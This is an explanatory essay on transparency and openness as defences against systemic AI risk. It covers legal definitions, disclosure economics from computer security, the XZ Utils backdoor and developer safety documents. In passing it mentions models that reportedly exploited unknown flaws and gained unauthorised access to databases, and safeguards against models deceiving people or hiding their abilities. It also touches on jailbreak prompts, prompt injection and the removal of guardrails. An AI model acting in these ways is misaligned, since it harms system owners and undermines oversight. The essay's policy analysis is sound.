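# Transparency and openness as a defence against systemic risk from AI

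## What systemic risk and transparency mean, and the case for openness as a defence

Transparency and openness are two protections that researchers, campaigners and governments propose against the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build the most capable models know things about them that outsiders do not, such as what the models can do and where their safeguards fail. Supporters of transparency want companies to share more of this knowledge, for instance by publishing test results or reporting to a regulator. Supporters of openness want companies to release the models themselves so that anyone can examine them. Both groups expect outsiders to notice dangers that insiders missed or kept quiet about, and expect someone to then fix them.

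### Two meanings of systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk of harm that spreads across many organisations or a whole society because they are connected or depend on the same thing. The idea comes from finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace its history and quote a much-cited definition by Kaufman and Scott, who wrote of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". The bank runs of the 1930s are the usual example. A local bank failed, depositors elsewhere panicked and withdrew their money, and previously sound banks failed too. After the 2008 crisis, Schwarcz made this chain reaction part of the definition, describing one event that sets off successive losses across institutions or markets.

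Harm can also spread without passing from one organisation to the next, when many organisations depend on the same system. Hacker and colleagues point out that if a leading language model gives biased answers, the bias turns up in hiring, lending and content moderation at once, even though employers and lenders have no dealings with each other.

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk differently. Under *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the firms that build products on the model and on to their customers. High-impact capabilities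 are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

A Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. One model coaching one amateur through making a pathogen would be a systemic risk in this sense, even if no network of institutions failed first.

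The two senses overlap. The European Commission's Recital 110, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, includes the risk that one event starts a "chain reaction" affecting up to an entire city. But Hacker and colleagues think the legal definition is too narrow, and their examples are hard to rebut. A modest model embedded deep in critical infrastructure could do enormous damage and still fall outside the definition. A model can also lose its systemic-risk status simply because rivals have overtaken it, even though its users and risks haven't changed.

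The definition of systemic risk affects what outsiders need to see. If the danger is what one model can do, they need the developer's test results. If it is that many institutions depend on the same models, those results are of little use, and outsiders need to know which hospitals, banks and ministries rely on which model, information that no developer has in full.

### What counts as transparency, and what as openness

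Transparency means making information about an AI system, its developer or its use available to outsiders, whether the public or a selected few. Openness means making the system itself (its weights, data or code) available for anyone to inspect, use and change. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A developer can publish a long system card, which describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, without releasing the weights, or release the weights without disclosing how it tested the model. Releasing weights is also harder to reverse, because a developer can correct a misleading document but cannot recall copies of a model that others have already downloaded.

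Writers often treat transparency and openness together. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, describe openness as transparent weights, interoperable tools and public governance, which covers much of both. There is a reason to combine them, since some questions about a system can't be answered from a description alone. To measure how well a filter separates harmful text from harmless text, for example, a tester needs the filter's probability scores, which some commercial services do not supply.

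An open release does not guarantee that people can use or adapt a model in practice. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, separate the properties of a release from the actions it allows, and both from the effects its makers hope for. A licence may let everyone modify a model while the computing power to do so costs more than most people have. They also imagine an organisation that releases a language model for a minority dialect, with its weights, code and training data, so that speakers can adapt it to their needs. The speakers may not know that they are free to change it, or local institutions may adapt it once and then lack the staff to keep it running. In either case, the release would meet most of the usual checklists for openness without achieving its purpose.

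Disclosures, whether of information or of a whole system, differ in what is revealed, to whom and when. The content might be a company's safety rules, a test result, an account of an accident or a model's weights. The recipient might be the public, a regulator, an auditor or a trusted group of firms. The disclosure might come before release, after an incident or after a repair.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon. If she tells only the developer, the developer can block it, but other developers whose models have the same weakness won't learn about it. If she posts it online immediately, everyone can learn about it, including people who want the weapon, while it still works. If she posts it after the developer has fixed the problem, other researchers can study it at much less risk, though anyone who found it independently could use it in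 the meantime. She reveals the same prompt in each case, so the effect on safety depends on whom she tells and when. Software security has an established practice for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public later.

### The argument in four premises

Laid out as an argument, the case for transparency as a defence needs four premises:

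1. No single party sees the whole ecosystem of models, products and users.
2. Problems that stay out of sight go uncorrected.
3. People who learn of a problem can act on it, and will.
4. Defenders gain more from the information than attackers do.

Each can fail while the other three hold, and a given disclosure needs all four.

The safest assumption behind the case for openness is probably that no single party sees everything. A developer knows how it trained and tested a model. A hospital knows what its doctors ask the model and which answers turned out wrong, and the developer may never hear of it. Openness can still fail if nobody has the knowledge in the first place. A company cannot disclose the result of a test that no one ran, although a duty to publish may push it into running the test.

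The best-documented evidence that hidden problems go uncorrected comes from other industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how ExxonMobil researchers modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer from Stanford had warned its private task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. This secrecy plausibly delayed a response, though nobody can say by how much. The claim is weaker where insiders have their own reasons to fix what they find. Software companies routinely repair flaws without publicity, and an outsider's knowledge would not have made them act sooner.

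Much of the damning evidence against tobacco, the other case in the California report, was public, though the companies also hid some of their research. Studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The first federal rule, which required a single cautious line on the packet, came in 1966. A campaign to manufacture doubt about the public evidence delayed the response, so the case is mostly about whether people act on what they learn. Bommasani and colleagues themselves conclude that transparency alone is insufficient and that someone independent has to check what companies claim. Action can be slow even without deceit. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968.

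An outside expert who finds a flaw in a closed model and wants to fix it cannot do so, and has to persuade the developer to. François and colleagues note that where regulation is missing or unfinished, companies often take safety measures because they fear for their reputations. That fear gives outsiders some leverage, but more over a well-known company than over one its users have never heard of.

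François and colleagues borrow from computer security to discuss the balance between defenders and attackers. They quote officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), who report a general consensus among security professionals that open-sourcing security tools helps defenders more than it helps adversaries. One reason the officials give is that adversaries will often get the tools anyway. This is testimony from people with long experience, not a measurement, and it concerns a field in which defenders can usually fix the weakness a tool exposes. Where they have no fix, or where installing it takes months, open-sourcing the tool may help attackers more.

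The last two premises are also in tension, because a wider audience includes more people who could fix a problem and more who could exploit it. A confidential report to a regulator gives attackers almost nothing, but the response then depends on whether that one regulator has the staff and legal powers to act.

### Who makes the case

The best-known statement of the case is Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which dates from October 2023, around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, coordinated it with Columbia University. Its 1,821 signatories included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison", and wanted it to speed up independent research into the risks, give regulators better means of monitoring large systems,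 and let new companies into the market.

The signatories conceded that malicious people can abuse open models, but said the same is true of proprietary ones. They also admitted that they disagreed about how developers should release open-source AI. The statement is weak evidence because it appeals to history in general terms without examining a particular case, and because several signatories worked for companies that release open models. It matters mainly because it set the terms for later debate and asked for transparency and openness together.

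Mozilla and Columbia followed the letter with the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco on 19 November 2024. The proceedings, by François and colleagues, are more practical than the letter. Their central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system around a model at least as much as of the model itself. A developer who builds a medical transcription service on an open model can choose its filters, monitor its errors and prevent unexpected updates from changing its behaviour. Open tools for looking inside models, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, let outside researchers study how a model produces its answers.

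The participants found too few safety tests for languages other than English or for images and sound. They also found only limited defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

California's version relies more on transparency than on openness. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report by Bommasani and colleagues in September 2024, the same month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. It appeared in June 2025 with the motto "trust but verify". Companies know their own technology best, so the state lets them design their safety practices and has them publish what they do. Others can then check on the companies through independent evaluators, protected whistleblowers and reports of harm after release. The approach shaped California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, and similar laws followed in New York and Illinois.

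*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the reasoning behind that law. Legislators may lock in rules that do not work if they regulate early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. A law that makes companies produce evidence is meant to ease this dilemma by improving later rules.

### The case against

Some critics think openness helps people who would misuse AI. A company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse a request, notice a suspicious pattern of questions, close an account and correct a fault for every user at once. It loses these controls over a downloaded copy, and the person who holds the copy can train the model to stop refusing. The EU's legislators had this in mind when they listed "the potential to remove guardrails" in *Recital 110* among the influences on systemic risk. A weaker form of the worry applies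 to published information about models. A hacker who reads a detailed account of how a model passed a test of hacking skill also learns which model to use and roughly how to prompt it.

Defenders of openness reply that the right measure is marginal risk, the extra danger a release adds to what people could already do without it. If a comparable model or a good textbook is already easy to get, one more release changes little. CISA's officials were making the same point about hacking tools. This is a fair reply for most models, but it has much less force for the first model with a dangerous ability, because there is no comparable one to download, and for harms such as a new pathogen, which a software update can't fix.

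The Columbia proceedings do not settle the matter, because François and colleagues considered only accidents and misuse by people of low skill, leaving highly capable attacks for separate study. Their focus was reasonable, since careless deployment and casual abuse account for many of the harms AI does today and debates about openness tend to neglect them. But the risk of highly capable attacks has grown. By November 2026, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

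Other critics worry more that disclosure will replace action than that it will help attackers. Hacker and colleagues report a complaint by several legal scholars that the EU's duties on systemic risk may become "risk theatre", which looks like strong governance but leaves unclear what the risks are and who decides. A company can publish a careful account of a danger, meet its legal obligation and go on as before. The cigarette warning of 1966 is a precedent, since people went on smoking after it appeared. Bommasani and colleagues write that the tobacco companies lobbied for the single line on the packet because it kept stronger warnings off, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota.

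Few supporters of transparency would deny that this can happen. Besides disclosure, the EU's law requires developers of the models it classes as posing systemic risk to manage the risks they find. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 (2025) that it intended to create more transparency, and added that collective safety would depend in part on frontier developers. Supporters can also say, with Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, that evidence has to come before good rules. The strength of that answer depends on the follow-up, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list what California still has to do, which includes building its capacity to evaluate models and making sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Until the state does so, it will be taking much of what companies disclose on trust.

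## When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Long before anyone worried about AI, cryptographers, soldiers and locksmiths argued about whether disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. They reached different answers, mostly because some could fix exposed weaknesses more easily than others. The current debate about AI borrows heavily from computer security, which has tended to favour openness.

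### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. Armies had begun to send large numbers of messages by telegraph, and an enemy could capture the bulky codebooks that protected them. Kerckhoffs wanted security to depend on the key, a short secret that the sender and receiver could memorise and change at will.

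Kerckhoffs's principle is narrower than the slogan "no security through obscurity", though people often treat the two as the same. Kerckhoffs asked designers to assume that the enemy knows the design, which they can do without publishing it. He did not claim that publishing a design makes it strong. A weak cipher stays weak after publication, and more people then know how to break it. He also expected the key to stay secret. Many governments still keep the ciphers for their classified messages secret as an extra layer of protection.

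The principle also suggests relying on the secrets that are easiest to replace. In October 2025, Bruce Schneier's blog carried a report that hackers had broken into F5, a maker of networking products, and obtained source code, some customers' settings and notes on flaws the company had not yet repaired. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes but not its source code, so the thieves can keep using what they took until the company finds and fixes the flaws.

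Cryptographers also favour publishing designs because outsiders will then test them. They trust widely used ciphers largely because many capable people have tried to break them and failed. AI systems are now being used to test cryptographic designs too. Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* describes two results from Anthropic's Claude Mythos model: an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme, and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher.

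An AI model has no obvious counterpart to a cryptographic key. Its refusals come from training, so if they fail, the developer can't restore them by changing a short number.

### First attacks and repeated attacks

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) examined two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer experts said "there is no security through obscurity", while American wartime propaganda warned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire argued that each holds under different conditions, and he sorted disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

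| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: facts that everyone can already find | Open source: review of widely used code |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: the position of hidden mines | Information sharing: a warning that both sides could use |

In an early draft of *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) set out three factors that determine how much a secret is worth: whether attackers strike once or repeatedly, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they can pass on what they learn to other attackers. His example was a pit covered with leaves, with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The first trespasser may well fall in, but if he survives and radios his friends, they will walk around it. A hidden camera, by contrast, can film any number of intruders without revealing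 its location.

Secrecy gives most software little lasting protection, because attackers can try repeatedly and share what they learn. Swire imagined a program with twelve possible ways in, eleven of them with traps that permanently freeze the program. A hacker with only one copy would be foolish to try, but one with many copies can test each path in turn and post the answer online. When Swire wrote, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. Repeated attacks also give designers a reason to fix flaws, so an open system may improve over time in a way that a hidden one does not.

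The case for open source assumes that disclosure tells attackers little they don't already know, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to the people who need them. Swire doubted the first assumption in particular. Network security experts told him that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers follow a script without understanding it and get stuck when a step fails. So he thought it could make sense to delay a public warning until a patch is ready.

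The model is hard to apply because defenders rarely know how much attackers learn. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, pointed out that defenders who underestimate this will make bad decisions, for example by assuming that an attack will take weeks to work out. Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate. A harsher critic, Aitel (2004) of the security firm Immunity, objected on the Full Disclosure mailing list that researchers study software on machines they control and can reset as often as they like. Swire took this as support for his point about repeated attacks. Aitel replied that analysing a program is different from breaking into a live computer.

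Aitel allowed an exception for web applications, which run on someone else's machine, and commercial chatbots belong in the same category. An attacker has to send each attempt to the developer, who can change the defences before the next one, whereas anyone who has downloaded the weights can experiment in private. Developers probably also have good reason to keep the details of their misuse monitoring secret, since monitoring works more like Swire's camera than his pit. The secrecy is imperfect, because users whose accounts are closed can infer that the monitoring detected something.

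### When the two effects cancel

Swire's table leaves open what happens when disclosure helps both attackers and defenders. Ross Anderson concluded in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under the usual assumptions of reliability theory, making flaws easier to find helps both sides equally, so an open system is as secure as a closed one in the long run.

The argument starts with how testing removes bugs. Suppose a bug appears on average ε times per hour of testing. The chance that testers have not found it after t hours is e^(−εt), so its expected contribution to the remaining failure rate is ε × e^(−εt). That contribution falls quickly for an obvious bug and very slowly for an obscure one.

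A large program has a few bugs that appear constantly and a great many that almost never appear. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the argument, shows that over a wide range the number of bugs with rate ε is roughly proportional to K/ε, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Adding up their contributions gives the overall rate E at which flaws surface:

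E(t) ≈ ∫ (K/ε) × ε × e^(−εt) dε = K ∫ e^(−εt) dε ≈ K/t

Doubling the hours of testing halves the failure rate. This matches engineers' experience that a system needs roughly 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures.

Suppose the vendor hides the source code, making every bug λ times harder to find. If this hampered only attackers, they would find flaws at a rate of K/(λt). But the defenders have tested under the same handicap, so their t hours of work have achieved only as much as t/λ hours with the source code. Replacing t with t/λ gives K/(λ × t/λ) = K/t, the same rate as with open code, because the extra bugs the defenders have missed offset the attackers' slower search.

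An example with hypothetical numbers shows the cancellation. Let K = 1, and suppose defenders test a closed program for t = 10,000 hours. Attackers then find a flaw about once every 10,000 hours. If the program had been open from the start and openness made everyone search ten times faster, the defenders' work would have been equivalent to 100,000 hours of closed testing. An attacker searching at the old speed would need 100,000 hours to find a flaw, but attackers also search ten times faster, so they still need 10,000 hours.

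Openness helps attackers more if the defenders cannot keep up. Suppose the attackers' search still speeds up tenfold, but effective repair speeds up only threefold because the maintainers are short of time. The defenders' work is now equivalent to 30,000 hours. Attackers find flaws at a rate of 10/30,000 per hour, or one every 3,000 hours, which is about 3.3 times as often as in the closed program. In general, the attackers' rate is multiplied by their own speed-up divided by the defenders' speed-up, so openness makes the system safer if repair speeds up more than attack does.

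A factor of ten is also on the high side. Anderson cites an estimate of between three and five for mature systems.

Timing can also change the result, because the formula describes a system in a steady state. If a company tests a program in secret for 10,000 hours and then publishes the code, attackers immediately search ten times faster, while defenders have had no time to benefit. With the same illustrative numbers, attackers would at first find a flaw every 1,000 hours. A company therefore has reason to let its own testers search for flaws with access to the code before it opens a closed system.

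Anderson's proof that open and closed systems are equally secure assumes that there are many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that vendors fix them at once. He did not believe the result holds for real systems, and he spent much of the later paper on how these conditions fail. According to a study he cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. His team gave one vendor nine months' notice of a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame.

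Bugs in a system may not be independent. For about 20 years, banks had protected cash machine PINs with special processors that few people outside the payments industry had looked at. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Anderson used this as an example of correlated flaws making a system brittle. It also shows that a long record without known attacks is weak evidence of security when few outsiders have looked for flaws.

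Attackers also have the advantage of needing only one flaw. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which surfaces once in a billion hours. Some bug will surface about every thousand hours, so an attacker can expect to find one in about that time. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, and has roughly a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker uses.

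Some departures from the ideal favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully if they know that strangers will read their code, and users of open products may be more willing and able to report faults. Hostility towards a vendor can favour closed products, because hostile outsiders often find more flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor, and Anderson thought that Windows might attract more of them than Linux. He noted that Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux in the early 2000s, so by his formula it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable, but both had about fifty reported flaws a year. He inferred that Linux was making up the difference through better code or more effective testing, though counts of reported flaws also depend on how hard people look.

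### What happened after software disclosures

In *Debating Full Disclosure*, Schneier argues that secrecy would help only if hackers could not find flaws themselves and vendors spent money fixing flaws the public didn't know about. He considers both assumptions false. The second is easier to study because researchers can see when a vendor released a patch.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that disclosure leads vendors to patch security flaws sooner. The study combined records from SecurityFocus, a public source of information on flaws, with those of CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to vendors and later publishes them. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so after the flaw became public as before.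 Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

This is good evidence that publicity makes vendors act, and the result held in a second data set. But it doesn't come from an experiment, so people may have published some flaws because a patch was close, and statistical methods can only partly correct for this. A patch also doesn't protect users until they install it.

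The evidence on attackers is more mixed. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, found little data on attacks that followed disclosure. The main exception was work by Browne and colleagues, who found that the total number of exploits grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. On that pattern, half of the attacks in the first hundred days come in the first 25, so a late patch cannot prevent many of them.

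Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, decoy computers that record attempted break-ins, to study whether disclosure makes attacks more frequent. Attacks on still-secret flaws rose slowly over time, which supports Schneier's view that some attackers find flaws for themselves. When a vendor released a patch for a flaw that had not been public, attacks spiked and then declined. A patch also discloses the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what changed.

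Ransbotham and Mitra, in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011), used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company to compare attacks on flaws published immediately with attacks on flaws disclosed in other ways. After immediate disclosure, attacks began to spread sooner and reached slightly more of the target systems, but the total volume of attacks was slightly lower. One plausible explanation is that defenders also reacted sooner, which made the attacks less worthwhile.

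The vendor study suggests that the prospect of publicity is useful, and the two attack studies suggest that its timing matters, but none of this shows that publishing a flaw at once is best. In coordinated disclosure, the private warning often comes with a deadline, so the vendor feels the pressure of publicity but has time to prepare a patch.

Rescorla found that discovering flaws in a program reduces the number left very slowly, if at all. If so, patching one flaw barely makes the program harder to attack, but announcing it makes every unpatched copy easy to attack. Anderson called this argument against disclosure disturbing, and it is strong for obscure flaws that no attacker would have found. It is much weaker where attackers already know the flaw, or where programmers can learn from it how to avoid a whole class of flaws.

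### Many eyes and the XZ Utils backdoor

The software developer Eric Raymond popularised the idea that bugs are easy to find and fix when enough people examine the code. Anderson objected in 2002 that security depends on the scrutiny code actually gets. Volunteers tend to fix the failures that irritate them. He doubted that they would examine dull components, such as the software for a smartcard reader, as closely as an enemy government might.

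XZ Utils is a set of file-compression programs included in most Linux systems. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. From late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements, while other accounts, which investigators suspect were part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands remotely.

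Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks later. While measuring performance, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and posted his findings publicly on 29 March 2024. Linux distributors quickly withdrew the affected versions, which had mostly reached test releases and not yet the stable systems that most servers run.

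Supporters of open source can fairly point out that Freund didn't work for the XZ project or a distributor, and didn't need anyone's permission to investigate. If the program had been closed source, he might have noticed the slow logins but been unable to find the cause. He could also warn everyone at once, and the distributors could act on his evidence without waiting for a vendor.

But nobody found the backdoor by reading the code. Jia Tan hid the harmful part in files that looked like test data, and put the instructions that activated it only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where a reviewer would normally look. Openness also helped the attacker, because a stranger could earn control of the project by doing good work for an exhausted maintainer. The discovery owed a lot to luck, since a backdoor that didn't slow down logins might have reached the stable releases.

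The XZ case supports a weaker claim than Raymond's. Public code lets a curious person trace a problem to its source, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will look. Many organisations depended on XZ, and very few people maintained it. This combination increases systemic risk because a flaw in a neglected component reaches everyone who uses it.

### Why AI research may be different

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the larger versions, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, and one of them criticised OpenAI's delay by pointing out that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

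Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that both sides of the debate over publishing AI research borrow too freely from computer security. They accept that publishing software flaws often helps defenders. A vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. How much defenders benefit depends on the patch gap, the time before users install the patch.

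Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to any lock the master key opens. The only simple remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering differs even more from software, since a design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours defend against one. When Schneier offered virologists lessons from computer security about keeping research secret, he said he could not judge the value or harm of any particular biological study.

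Shevlane and Dafoe give three reasons why AI research is less like software than AI researchers tend to assume. The first is that much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise each other by voice. This seems right, though social defences can still help. A company can require staff to confirm any large payment through a second channel, which works however good the imitation becomes. But every company has to adopt the rule separately, and families have to adopt something like it too.

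Some argue that detection offers less protection than people hope. Grover's developers released their model, which wrote fake news articles, partly to help others detect such text. When they used their own detector to discard the articles it could catch, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many such examples. A detector for cloned voices might have to listen to everyone's calls and would sometimes flag real people. This is a strong argument against relying on detectors, and a reason not to give the best ones to everybody. The argument is weaker where defenders can check for a problem directly, as when a programmer tests a suspected flaw in software.

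Third, publication helps attackers more when defenders would have made the discovery anyway and attackers would not. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers and are likely to discover what a paper would tell them, while most wrongdoers could not. The argument works for a platform such as Facebook, the original example. It works less well for hospitals, schools and small firms, which also have to defend themselves and are no more likely than a petty criminal to make the discovery on their own.

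Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They deal mainly with deliberate misuse and set aside publication's other benefits, such as scientific progress. Much of what outsiders want to know about AI does not concern deliberate misuse. If a developer reveals that its model gives biased answers about job applicants, or that many banks rely on it, the information may be very useful to the people affected and of little use to most attackers.

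They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. In their view, researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This conflicts with the argument from marginal risk, at least when the comparison includes work that others are about to publish. If every laboratory publishes because it expects its rivals to, the prediction is self-fulfilling. But a laboratory that holds back alone, while its rivals release equivalent work, loses the defensive benefits and prevents very little misuse. Their rule makes most sense when few enough laboratories can do the work that they can coordinate.

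Developers can usually publish some parts of their work and withhold others. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a disclosure to help most those people who can use it but could not have discovered it themselves. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and trained weights help those who lack the money to train a model. A developer worried about misuse by amateurs can therefore publish its findings and withhold the code and weights, though others may later use the findings to build their own.

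## What AI developers publish about their models and safety practices

The largest AI developers publish two main kinds of safety document: system cards, which come out with new models, and safety frameworks, which set out in advance how the company will judge when a model is dangerous and what it will then do. Neither contains weights or much code, so by Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning an amateur attacker should gain little from them. The bigger concern is that defenders may also gain little.

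### From an internal test to an outside reader

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which means OpenAI thought it might help people do significant harm by hacking. At that level the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

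OpenAI replied that it hadn't needed the extra safeguards. It had written in the system card that they applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed the model lacked that ability. But the company also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on its experts' judgement and on tests it believed could stand in for such a measure.

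Even with a direct test, a developer has to choose which results to report. In a hypothetical example, a team gives a model ten attempts to break into a practice network in each of three set-ups. The model never succeeds without tools, succeeds once with standard tools, and succeeds six times with tools tuned for it by an expert. The company could truthfully report a success rate of 10% for the standard set-up, 23% overall or 60% for the best set-up. A hospital worried about skilled attackers needs the 60% figure, but if the company publishes only the 10% figure, the hospital can't tell that the higher one exists.

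Developers often summarise their test results without publishing what readers need to check them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined what 13 developers of general-purpose models disclosed. Twelve published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and outsiders could repeat only IBM's tests. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model scored well because of its abilities or because its training data included the answers.

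Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason why developers publish more about their models' abilities than about the risks. Good results on abilities help sell a model, while bad results on risks could help people who sue the company.

Companies also leave out details on purpose. California's SB 53 lets them redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Some reasons for secrecy are better than others. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design, could help competitors and bad actors reverse-engineer its methods. Anthropic gave the same stock answer, that the information was proprietary, for 27 of the 100 items on which Wan and colleagues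 scored it. Both companies and six others did disclose how they protect their models' weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues think disclosure at that level reduces security little, if at all.

Officials can receive redacted material too. California's attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the claim.

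Finally, the developer assesses its own compliance. OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework, chose the tests, interpreted the wording and decided, with the support of its internal Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

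The published documents let outsiders spot a possible breach within days, which they could hardly have done if OpenAI had kept its framework private. But nobody could settle the matter without the full test results or access to the model. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked about the case.

### What the law makes companies publish

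Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily, but SB 53 has made some of them compulsory since January 2026. The law covers frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Few companies had said publicly that they had passed that threshold when the governor signed the law, but Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030.

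California's SB-53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new model, but most of the required contents are basic. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Only developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

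A smaller company could therefore train a very capable model and lawfully publish nothing about whether the model helps people make weapons. This gap probably matters little for now, because few small companies can afford to train on this scale. But a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's revenue, and more small companies will be able to train such models if training gets cheaper.

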